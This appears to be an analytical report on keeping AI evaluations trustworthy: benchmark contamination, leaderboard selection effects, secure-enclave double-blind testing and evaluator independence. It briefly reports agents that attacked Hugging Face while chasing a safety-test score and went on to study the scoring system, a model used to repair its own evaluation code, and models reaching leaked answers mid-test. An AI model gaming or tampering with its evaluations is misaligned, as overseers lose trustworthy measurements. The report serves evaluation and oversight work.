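In Tier 4, the model did better on the held-out problems, the opposite of what cheating would produce, although those problems may be easier. In Tiers 1–3, it did 10 points better on problems whose solutions OpenAI had, but with only 53 held-out problems, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 15 points. That comparison also can't show whether seeing the questions helped, because OpenAI had seen all of them. Running other companies' models on both groups would show whether one group is easier, and a larger held-out group would make a small advantage detectable.

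Secrecy also meant that few people could notice errors in FrontierMath, though it may not have caused them. Only 12 of the problems are public. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The next month Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the full set, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

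When a test is public, outsiders can check its answers and grading. Schaeffer and colleagues ran the MATH benchmark's official solutions through a widely used grading program, which marked about 30% of them as wrong. They worked with its developers to fix the program.

A private evaluator can also favour a customer without showing it any test questions. Bansal and Maini (2024), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, were concerned about companies such as Scale AI, which sell training data to AI developers and also rank those developers' models on secret tests. If the same people write the training data and grade the test, a customer's model may learn the graders' preferences.

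Bansal and Maini simulated this with language-model judges, which show the same favouritism towards models trained on their text. They trained two copies of a Mistral model, one on answers from GPT-4o and the other on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two copies' replies to 805 new requests. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 51% of the time, while Claude preferred that copy 39% of the time. Keeping the requests secret did not prevent this 12-point difference. The size of the effect could be quite different among human graders.

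### Publishing only the best of many attempts

Meta tried 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had another 16 variants on a separate ranking for models that handle images, and that only some companies tested privately in this way.

Testing many variants raises the published score even if they are all equally good. Suppose each variant's true score is $\beta$, and its measured score differs from that by a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, called the standard error. The highest of $N$ measured scores is on average about

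$$\beta + \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N-\tfrac{3}{8}}{N+\tfrac{1}{4}}\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations. For 27 variants the fraction in brackets is 0.977, which corresponds to 2.0. The company can therefore expect to publish a score two standard errors above the truth without having improved anything. Much of the gain comes early, since ten variants already give about 1.5 standard errors.

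Singh and colleagues tried this on the real ranking by submitting two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is the usual 95% interval, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points above their average by chance. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them.

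The paper's own simulation is harder to use because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Several of its authors work for Cohere, which competes in the ranking, although the calculation above doesn't depend on their data.

When the variants differ in quality, as Meta's presumably did, the one with the highest score also tends to be a better model. Its published score is still too high on average, because the top score partly reflects luck. An evaluator can correct this by scoring the winner only on votes collected after it was chosen. Singh and colleagues proposed publishing every score permanently and limiting each company to a few private variants at a time, perhaps three.

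LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, rejected the charge of unfairness and said that any company could submit more models. The researchers doubted that everyone knew this, because they found no private models from academic laboratories in the three months they tracked. Equal access would not solve the statistical problem, however. If companies each submitted 27 variants, their published scores would all be too high, and any that submitted only one would fall behind.

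### Every question sent to a company's servers

Chatbot Arena also supplies companies with test questions, because a company that runs its own model for the Arena receives every prompt users send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena prompts, while 83 models with openly available weights together received less than a third.

To measure how much these prompts help, the researchers trained models on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the models improved little on other tasks. A company with many Arena prompts can therefore climb rankings based on similar prompts without making its model much better in general.

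Held-out test questions reach a company's servers in the same way as Arena prompts, though Arena prompts are not secret. Evaluators can ask for a zero-logging contract, in which the company agrees to store none of the questions, or only what the law requires. One commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* pointed to a service of this kind from OpenAI. The same commenter put the odds at 2 to 1 or better that the company would not take test questions from its logs, because of the bad publicity, the risk of whistle-blowers and its internal privacy rules. Those odds are only a guess, but they imply up to a one-in-three chance of a leak, which is far too high for an important safety test.

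A zero-logging contract has to cover more than storage, because safety filters or monitoring staff may process a question while the model is answering it. Secure enclaves are meant to replace trust in the company with a technical guarantee.

In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) recommend treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares its questions online or sends them to a model over a network. Under this stricter rule, an evaluator could use each question on a commercial model only once.

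The rule makes sense for a company's next model, which could train on the questions, but the model that just answered them was already finished. An evaluator could therefore send the same questions to several companies' finished models within a few days and then retire the questions. Each company would have to freeze its model before the first question went out, to prevent last-minute changes.

How much a company gains from a logged question also depends on whether it needs the answer. Xu and colleagues distinguish leaks of the question alone from leaks that include the answer. A company that finds a difficult maths problem in its logs still has to solve it, or pay someone who can. With a safety test, the question alone may be enough, because the right response to many dangerous requests is to refuse. Secret safety prompts therefore need better protection than secret maths problems.

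### Models that find the answers during the test

A model with access to the web may come across a test's answers while taking it. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that require a model to search for obscure facts, and some of the answers have leaked onto the web. On 6 March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's scores on this test after an improved check found what the company called "unintended solutions".

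The corrections were small. For a single copy of the model, the improved check found three more such cases, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a team of copies working together, it found 11. Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and reran those questions, and the model still got eight right, so the team's score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, lost 0.71 points when Anthropic marked nine of its answers wrong for the same reason.

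These leaks hardly affected the overall result, and Anthropic found them because it kept looking after publishing the scores. But the original check had missed all of them, and a company with less interest in correcting a flattering score might not have looked again. An outside evaluator would need the full transcripts to do the same search.

For another test, Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked the model's access to a list of websites that might contain answers. A second Claude model read every transcript and flagged suspicious ones, which staff then checked by hand. A blocklist works only for copies of the answers that someone already knows about, so reviewing transcripts is the more important safeguard. That review relies partly on one Claude model to check another.

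Deciding what counts as cheating can be hard. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 FrontierMath problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The mathematician who wrote the problem had not known about the preprint, according to Epoch AI. A human researcher would be praised for finding it. The result shows skill at searching the literature, but it is weaker evidence of the mathematical reasoning that the problem was supposed to test.

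A model may also do much more than search the web. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to do well on an internal safety test, and that they went on to study the scoring system even after finding the answers.

Developers themselves sometimes give a model access to the system that tests it. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software that was evaluating it, because staff were short of time. The company did not think this created a significant risk, because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals, but it warned that staff might come to accept changes to the test software that they did not fully understand. A simple precaution would be to use an older model for this work and keep the one under test away from the questions and the scoring code.

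Transcripts of a finished test can compromise later tests. Claude Opus 4.6's training data included public web pages and conversations that users had agreed to share. An evaluator who posts transcripts online, or runs a test from an account with sharing turned on, could therefore expose the questions to a future model. The transcripts would also show what a test looks like, which might help that model recognise the next one.

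### Designs meant to keep the questions secret

Google keeps the questions in some of its safety tests secret from the developers of its Gemini models. Staff outside the development team run these tests, which the company calls assurance evaluations, and share their general findings with the developers. This is an ethical wall inside one company, so the questions never have to reach a competitor or an outside server, but it has the same weaknesses as a bank's ethical wall.

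MLCommons keeps the 12,000 official AILuminate prompts confidential, but it has to send them to the chatbot it is grading. Ghosh and colleagues describe a test with one prompt and one reply at a time, so the chatbot receives each prompt in full, in a form that can be copied. If the chatbot runs on its developer's servers, a single grading could expose the whole official set to the developer. If MLCommons kept other prompts in reserve, it could use them to replace the exposed ones, and drawing both sets from the same pool would keep the difficulty about the same.

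A reserve would last longer if each grading used only a random sample of prompts. Suppose a chatbot gives violating answers to 5% of prompts. With all 12,000 prompts, the margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points, and with 1,000 it is about 1.4. The larger margin might be good enough for an overall grade, and the prompts would last 12 times as long. But the sample would include only about 83 prompts for each of the 12 kinds of harm, with a margin of almost 5 points, so MLCommons could no longer say much about any one kind.

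The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) instead has developers submit their models to a closed test environment, where it runs them on data the developers have not seen and publishes the results. Its voluntary programme, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, is due to begin testing in summer 2026. The first tasks involve genomics, events in videos, and quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor structures. NIST plans four phases and will accept only a very limited number of outside models and tests in the first.

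NIST treats both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for material that is sensitive but not classified. A company may not think this protects the weights of its most valuable model well enough. NIST also invites outside organisations to supply test data, and a supplier that builds its own models would know the questions in advance. NIST could prevent this by barring suppliers from entering tests that use their own data. NIST also warns that results on so few tasks do not show how a model would perform on new ones.

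Timed contests need to keep their questions secret only for a short time. Sculley and colleagues, who have all worked for Kaggle, recommend giving many independent teams a new task for a limited period. The contest ends before anyone has time to train a new model on leaked questions, and the organisers write a new task for the next contest. Nobody can later repeat exactly the same test on a new model, but they accept this because they consider a reliable result more important than a repeatable one. They would repeat the procedure with new questions.

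Kaggle's own contests have still leaked. In a 2021 contest, teams had to find artificial alien signals hidden in radio telescope data. The organisers had processed the files in order of the correct answer, so contestants could predict the answers from the time each file was saved. They could also detect the artificial signals because the software had stored them with less numerical precision than the real data. In a 2019 contest on predicting earthquakes, a few teams gained an advantage from a research paper that included a graph and summary statistics of the test data. Keeping the questions secret would not have prevented any of these leaks.

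The four designs leave different people with access to the questions, and different things for outsiders to take on trust.

| Design | Who still sees the questions | What outsiders cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Google's internal tests | Google's testing staff | The questions, the marking and the wall itself |
| AILuminate | Prompt suppliers, MLCommons and any company whose servers run the chatbot | Whether the official prompts are fair and free of errors |
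| AITE | NIST and the organisation that supplied the data | The quality of the test data |
| Timed contests | The organisers and any company whose servers run a competing model | How a later model would do on the same questions |

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* project also includes a set of unsolved problems and programs that check proposed solutions. Epoch charges for access to those programs and has promised to offer it to everyone on the same terms, in contrast to OpenAI's exclusive access to the original problems.

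A related test uses unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI publishes the problems, since there is no answer key to leak, and lists every solution. By the end of October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the problems. The newest model Epoch had tested had a published training cutoff of June 2026, before any of those solutions appeared.

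Once a solution is published, later models can train on it, so the problem no longer works as a blind test. Models can also pick up partial results from earlier papers, as GPT-5.4 Pro did with the 2011 preprint. The approach works only where someone can reliably check an answer that nobody knew beforehand. Mathematicians can often do that with a computer-checked proof, but nobody can prove in the same way that a chatbot's advice was safe.

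## Running a secret test on a secret model inside a secure enclave

Most safety tests have no equivalent of a computer-checked proof, so they still depend on questions the developer has not seen. An evaluator who sends these questions to the developer's servers reveals them to the developer. If the developer instead hands over the model's weights, the evaluator could copy them or have them stolen.

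Evaluators can keep their questions secret when testing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run in private. With commercial models, they usually have to risk exposing their questions. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received the weights of a leading company's model just to keep a test secret.

Bucknall and colleagues considered three ways to run a secret test on a secret model. The first is a neutral intermediary who could see both the model and the test. This needs no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. The second is zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets a developer prove facts about a model without revealing it, but the proposals Bucknall and colleagues reviewed let the developer see the whole audit. The third is a secure enclave, a part of a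 chip that keeps data encrypted in memory so even the machine's operator cannot read it.

### How an enclave protects one user

An enclave guards against two risks of renting a computer from a cloud company. The company could read the customer's data, or it could run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back false results.

1. **Keys in the chip.** The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
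2. **Encrypted memory.** Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything it writes to disk.
3. **Measurement.** As the machine starts up, each layer of software computes a hash, or cryptographic fingerprint, of the next layer before handing over control.
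4. **Attestation.** The chip signs a report that lists the hashes. The report includes a random number supplied by the user, so the cloud company can't reuse an old report. It also includes a public key that the enclave has just created, which ensures that the user's encrypted connection ends inside that enclave and not on some other machine.
5. **Reproducible builds.** A hash shows that the software hasn't changed, but not what it does. Programmers therefore publish the source code and arrange the build so that anyone who compiles it gets an identical file with an identical hash. If the operator has substituted other software, one outsider who rebuilds the code and gets a different hash can expose it.
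6. **Release of data.** The user compares the reported hashes with the expected ones and sends the data only if they all match.

Users can't rebuild the lowest layers, such as the processor's internal microcode, because Intel and AMD keep the source code closed. Users have to trust the manufacturer for these layers, as they already do for the signing keys. Every customer gets the same layers, which makes it hard to use them to target a particular customer.

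The software also has to be safe to run. If it allowed remote logins, an administrator could change the program after the chip had signed the report. Enclave software therefore does not support remote logins, keyboards or screens, and it restricts outgoing messages.

### The millionaires' problem

Those steps protect one user from the cloud company. An AI test has two users in the same enclave, the evaluator and the developer. Encryption does not protect them from each other, because the program has to decrypt both the questions and the weights to use them. The attestation report confirms which code is running, but that code could still send the questions back to the developer.

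Computer scientists explain the solution with a puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. Suppose Mira has $3 million and Tom has $5 million.

1. They agree on a short open-source program that takes two balances, names the richer person, deletes everything and shuts down.
2. Tom starts an enclave that runs the program.
3. Mira and Tom each request an attestation report and check that its hash matches the program they have read.
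4. Each sends a balance over an encrypted connection.
5. The enclave replies "Tom" to both of them.

Neither has to trust the other, because both have read the only program that will process their data. But Mira still learns from the answer that Tom has more than $3 million. If she could run the program as often as she liked, she could enter invented balances and halve the range of possible values each time. Twenty runs would narrow down any balance up to $10 million to within about $10. So they have to agree on the number of runs as well as the program, just as an evaluator has to limit attempts at a hidden test.

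### Approving code that nobody may read

Mira and Tom could read the whole program. But an AI developer doesn't want to show an evaluator its inference code (the software that turns weights and a question into an answer), because the code reveals how the model works. The evaluator may also want to hide its grading code, in which case each side would have to approve code it can't read.

Trask and colleagues get around this by breaking the code into small pieces. Even a secret program consists largely of basic operations from public software libraries, such as adding and multiplying arrays of numbers. The secret is how the developer combines them. A function that adds two arrays can't send anything over a network, so a program that uses only such functions can't either.

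The developer can therefore show the evaluator most of its code and black out the sensitive parts. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list. In a simple case, the visible code might load a question, pass it to a hidden block, encrypt the answer and send it to the evaluator. The hidden block could do arithmetic but could not open a network connection.

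The list controls where the data can go, but it doesn't guarantee that the hidden code matches the public product. A developer could use permitted arithmetic to make the tested model more cautious than the version its customers use, and the code would still pass the check.

PySyft, free software from the nonprofit OpenMined, manages the approvals. Either side can start the enclave and pay for it, but that side's only special power is to switch the enclave off. Both sides upload their material and review each other's code, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved. They also choose in advance who will receive the result.

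### The 2024 rehearsal

OpenMined first tried this for AI evaluation in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a trial that used no real secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential questions.

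Each organisation also supplied a mock version of its material, which had the right format but invented contents. A researcher used the mock versions to write the evaluation code. Staff at both organisations reviewed and approved the code. The enclave then ran it on the real material, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the material, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. People spent most of the remaining time working out and approving what to run. The test was tiny and nothing was at stake, so lawyers and security staff would presumably need much longer for a real one. Participants also found the technical detail excessive and wanted something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser.

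The evaluator could see GPT-2's architecture, the arrangement of its layers. This didn't matter for GPT-2, which is public, but Bucknall and colleagues considered the exposure a significant limitation because companies often keep their architectures secret.

### The 2026 test of Gemini

The first trial with real secrets on both sides used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model from Google. MLCommons supplied prompts from its AILuminate reserve, which no model had ever processed. The prompts covered dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime, and the suppliers had written them under strict confidentiality agreements.

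Google streamed the model's weights into an enclave on its own cloud service, and AVERI, the evaluation institute, supplied encrypted prompts. AVERI then decrypted the answers and its staff graded them, so the grading did not have to happen on Google's machine. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the responses either. This helps keep the prompts secret, because a chatbot's answer often repeats much of the question.

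Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second test on the same model, using its own private prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

| | 2024 trial | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 (public) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (proprietary) |
| Questions | Five rows of CAMEL-bio (public) | Unused AILuminate prompts, then a private Singaporean set |
| Cloud company | Microsoft | Google |
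| Main processor's protection | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
| AI chip | NVIDIA H100 | NVIDIA H100 |
| Who verified the attestation | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google |

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) says that AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. The trial shows that two organisations can complete the procedure with material they want to protect. No safety score was published, so outsiders learned nothing about how safe the model is.

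They also can't tell whether keeping the prompts secret affected the result. Running the AILuminate practice prompts in the same enclave would help, since a much better result on those would suggest that Google had trained the model on them.

### What AVERI had to take on trust

Trask and colleagues report three gaps between their design and the actual test. The most serious is that AVERI could not inspect all the inference code or check it against the list of permitted functions. Some of Google's proprietary functions remained in the code because rewriting it to use only functions from open-source libraries would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The method meant to protect the evaluator from the developer therefore did not fully apply to those functions.

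The second gap is in the operating system. Google publishes the operating system's source code and expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can rebuild the system and get an identical file. AVERI had to trust that the published hash came from the published code.

Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, so AVERI was relying on Google to confirm that a Google machine was running the right Google software. An independent verifier would help, although someone would still have to trust it.

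Isaac and colleagues announced that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", which is a stronger claim than the technical report supports. The model ran behind a connection that passes messages only between programs on the same machine, which makes an accidental leak less likely. Google would probably have had to tamper with the system deliberately to read the prompts, but AVERI could not rule that out by inspection.

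Most of the evidence about the trial also comes from people who took part in it. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, including Trask, who lists OpenMined too. They deserve credit for describing the gaps, which an outsider would have struggled to find.

### Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which obtains secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. SecurityWeek explains that the attacker places a device between the computer's processor and memory and records the traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment costs under $1,000 and that two other attacks had appeared weeks earlier.

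The memory is still encrypted, but the chips encrypt it deterministically, so the same data in the same place always produces the same scrambled result. The researchers used those repetitions to work out the keys. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix.

In some cases the researchers obtained the key that signs attestation reports, even from fully updated machines. An attacker with that key could make an ordinary computer pass as a genuine enclave. The evaluator would check the report, find that every hash matched, and send the questions to a machine whose contents someone else could read. The researchers also showed that an attacker could use the stolen keys to defeat the protection on NVIDIA's AI chips.

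TEE.fail requires physical access, so a remote hacker can't use it. But the Gemini test ran on Google's cloud, and AVERI wanted to hide the prompts from Google. In their security argument, Trask and colleagues assume that the cloud company could break the enclave only with the chip manufacturer's help. With TEE.fail, a cloud company with skilled staff might not need that help.

The company would still have to commit deliberate fraud, and discovery could ruin its cloud business. The more ordinary danger is that test questions end up in a log that someone later adds to the training data. Even an enclave that a determined insider could defeat greatly reduces that danger. However, Isaac and colleagues recommend the method particularly for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies, where a leak could do the most damage and evaluators have more reason to worry about a determined attacker.

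The two sides could use a machine that neither owns, as in the 2024 trial, which ran on Microsoft's cloud. The developer would then have to trust another company, possibly a competitor, with its weights. The two sides could also put the machine in a neutral data centre and both watch the room. This would bring back a trusted intermediary, but one that would only have to guard a locked room and would not need to see the questions or the weights.

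### Models too large for one chip

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fit on a single H100 chip, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. If each weight takes up one byte, the chip can hold at most 80 billion weights. A model with a trillion weights would need at least 13 chips for the weights alone, plus memory for its working data. The chips would have to exchange data constantly over encrypted connections. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned in 2024 that the timing of that traffic could reveal secrets about the model. Trask and colleagues describe large clusters of chips as their next step.

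*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) provides some evidence on how much an enclave slows a model. It is a post on the website of Tinfoil, whose enclave service was used in the test. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, on eight H200 chips. The enclave protection slowed ordinary use by 6.7%. When the researchers also used a tool that records the model's internal activity, the protection slowed it by 33.4%.

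Encryption mainly slows the connection between the main processor and the AI chips, not the chips' own calculations. A model normally needs few instructions over that connection, because the chips replay a saved sequence of operations for each token. The recording tool can't work during a replay, so when it is in use, the main processor has to send hundreds of separate instructions per token, and encryption delays each one.

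A separate set of measurements supports this explanation. With replay switched off and no recording tool, the protection added 33.1% to the running time, compared with 38.3% with the tool. Switching off replay slowed the model much more than the encryption did, making the unprotected model about 3.6 times slower. An evaluator who wants to look inside a model would face most of the slowdown even without an enclave.

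These results suggest that enclaves can be fast enough for testing models this large. They don't show that a company would entrust secret weights to such a system, because the model was GLM-5.1, whose weights anyone can download.

Access to a model's internals also lets the evaluator learn more about its design. Bucknall and colleagues cite an attack that used only a model's output probabilities to work out the size of one of its internal layers. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the ICML 2026 conference, proposes a standard interface that would give auditors useful internal signals but not the weights, and would control how much information can leave the enclave. The developer would then limit results for the same reason that an evaluator might limit attempts at a test.

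### The dispute over "double-blind"

Stella Biderman, an AI researcher, objected that the Gemini trial was not double-blind in the scientific sense because the evaluators knew whose model they were testing. She is right by the standards of a drug trial. The enclave could not stop AVERI's graders from being too generous or too harsh towards Google.

Trask and colleagues use the term to mean mutual secrecy, but a reader who knows it from medicine could easily think that the graders were blinded too.

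An evaluator could add that kind of blinding with little technical work. AVERI could run several open-weight models on its own computers without exposing the reserve prompts to anyone. A colleague could then mix in those models' answers as decoys and remove all the model names before grading.

### What secrecy leaves unsettled

Even a perfect enclave would not show that the model under test is the one the public uses. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing about its design, but someone would still have to confirm that the public service runs the version with that identifier.

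Enclaves could help if companies also used them to serve ordinary customers. A whitepaper from Anthropic sets out principles for such a service, which could protect users' conversations and the model's weights. If the attestation reports included a hash of the weights, an evaluator could check that the tested and public models were identical. Until then, an evaluator could send the same harmless questions to both and compare how often they refuse. This would catch a crude substitution but could miss one that affected only dangerous requests.

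Secrecy also keeps bad questions from being challenged. In this trial, Google's staff could not dispute the grades either, because they never saw the answers. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an outside body could accredit evaluators, and that tests on less sensitive subjects could be more open. A third party could also review a sample of the prompts and grades, if it did not share them with the developer.

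An enclave can stop questions from leaking during a test, but it can't show that they were secret beforehand. The questions in the AILuminate reserve had never been given to a model, but Google's training data could still have included close variants of them.

A secure enclave could also be used to check whether test questions appear in a model's training data. Google would load its training data into the enclave, the evaluator would load the questions, and a program that both had approved would report only how many questions had a close match. No person would need to see both the test and the training data. The search would miss thoroughly reworded questions, and Google would have to prove that it had loaded all its training data.

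## Independence rules for AI evaluators and who checks them

A secure enclave can hide test questions from a company, but it can't remove the conflict of interest of an evaluator who hopes to work there. Evaluators have started writing rules about these conflicts, and a few US states have passed laws on independent evaluation.

### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 is a 19-page standard and checklist for outside evaluations of AI systems. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published it on 4 December 2025. Transluce evaluates AI systems itself and, according to its *Governance* page, founded and chairs the Forum. METR's *november 2025 progress report* (2025) adds that METR staff contributed to the standard. Evaluators therefore helped write the rules they now follow, which often happens when a profession is new but is a good reason to look for what the rules leave out.

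Sections 2.2 and 2.4 of AEF-1 deal most directly with separation. Under Section 2.2, the company under test must not have had organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Under Section 2.4, evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake that a competitor of the tested company holds in them and whether anyone on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company or a direct competitor.

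AEF-1 therefore forbids control by the tested company, but handles many other ties through disclosure. A bank using an ethical wall would move a conflicted person to other work. With disclosure, that person stays on the evaluation and readers must decide how far to discount the result, which is hard when they don't know how much the tie mattered.

In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum set out broader conditions in an open letter about embedded evaluators. The Forum says AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that evaluators should refuse any payment that depends on their findings. A company could still pay a fixed fee, and the evaluator may still want the company to hire it again.

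The letter also says evaluators should have the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, and be able to speak to employees one-on-one and to the board without a filter. A company would have limited time to make redactions before publication, and could redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. More than 100 people signed, including Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, and Stella Biderman, who had objected to calling the Gemini test double-blind. The letter cites AEF-1 as an example of such terms but says such conditions still need to be "standardized, codified, and enforced".

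### Job offers, sisters and donors

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the Forum's members are independent. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) maps their links to AI companies and to charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on AI risk. He says billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how readers would feel if the same arrangement produced inspectors for oil companies.

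A map of links does not show that any of them changed a finding. Bak-Coleman says his argument is about the structure and how far the public can trust it, not the intentions of individuals. He also uses a test from METR's own conflict policy: whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust the assessment materially less.

People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He read it and wrote a second post in December, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, which is more useful than the first because it names specific gaps. In his hypothetical example, an evaluator called Andy co-founds an AI company with his sister, then gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluation group. Their father, who had heard their pitch to invest in the company, funds the group through his charity. While Andy is evaluating the company, his sister offers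 him a job there at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman says that no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of this.

Much of the problem comes from the word "simultaneously," which leaves out a job that ended last month, a finished consulting contract and a job offer for next month. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

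In one of Bak-Coleman's real examples, a person who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was "No". His source is the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR seems to have told readers about the talks anyway. This counts in METR's favour, but readers learned about the talks because METR was candid, not because the checklist question required it. Section 2.4 does include a general duty to disclose conflicts, which an honest evaluator could take to cover a job offer, but the specific questions are meant for evaluators who would rather not consider whether it does.

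Section 2.2 mentions only the company under test, so a competitor such as Anthropic could control an evaluator that assesses OpenAI without breaking that clause. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman adds that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

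The Forum's September letter is stricter on this point. It says AI companies in general should not own or govern an embedded evaluator, though a minority investment might still be acceptable. When American heart specialists write treatment guidelines, a panel member with a link to a competing drug company can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations it affects. An evaluation team could similarly let someone with a tie to a rival lab run tests but not settle the conclusions.

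### Evaluators who want to be invited back

Bak-Coleman's hardest objection is that AEF-1 can't stop a company from using future access as leverage. An evaluator with no shares, no job offer and no donor may still soften a report to get access to the next model.

METR has described this pressure in its own work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their best internal models and private information about how they used and monitored them. METR says it depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise and its later decisions. It challenged redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason. It also left out some unflattering claims that it judged neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

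METR stands by its conclusions, and a report can be accurate even if it isn't meant for comparisons. But METR let any company withdraw without public notice until the company approved the use of its private information. This option favours companies that expect a bad result, because they can avoid publication without harming their reputation. If they do withdraw, the average result among the remaining companies will make the industry look better than it is.

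*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* suggests written access terms that last several years and include a renewal process. A company could then not punish a bad report by withholding its next model, at least until the contract ended. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotation, because evaluators who repeatedly return to the same company may become too familiar with it. Both are possible if the evaluation organisation keeps its contract but changes the people it sends.

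*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also lists security measures that a developer might want, such as company-managed devices, escorted access and activity logs. It warns that too much control over evaluators' notes and records could undermine their independence. The logs help prove that an evaluator took nothing, but they also compromise blinding by showing the company which files the evaluator is reading, and therefore what the evaluator suspects. A third party could hold the logs and open them only after an alleged breach.

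### Who may cut the report

Three METR publications from 2026 show how much the terms of publication can vary. Under the agreements for the *Frontier Risk Report*, companies could redact their own private information but had no right to approve the report as a whole. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it concedes was subjective.

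Anthropic had more power over a smaller project in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or stopped its publication. They say Anthropic made no redactions, and that they made minor changes to wording and method after its feedback but changed none of their conclusions.

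By then Anthropic had announced better terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially, and that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The update also names the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Whether Accenture would meet the requirements in the Forum's letter depends on how much other business it does with Anthropic.

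The first large report after that announcement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

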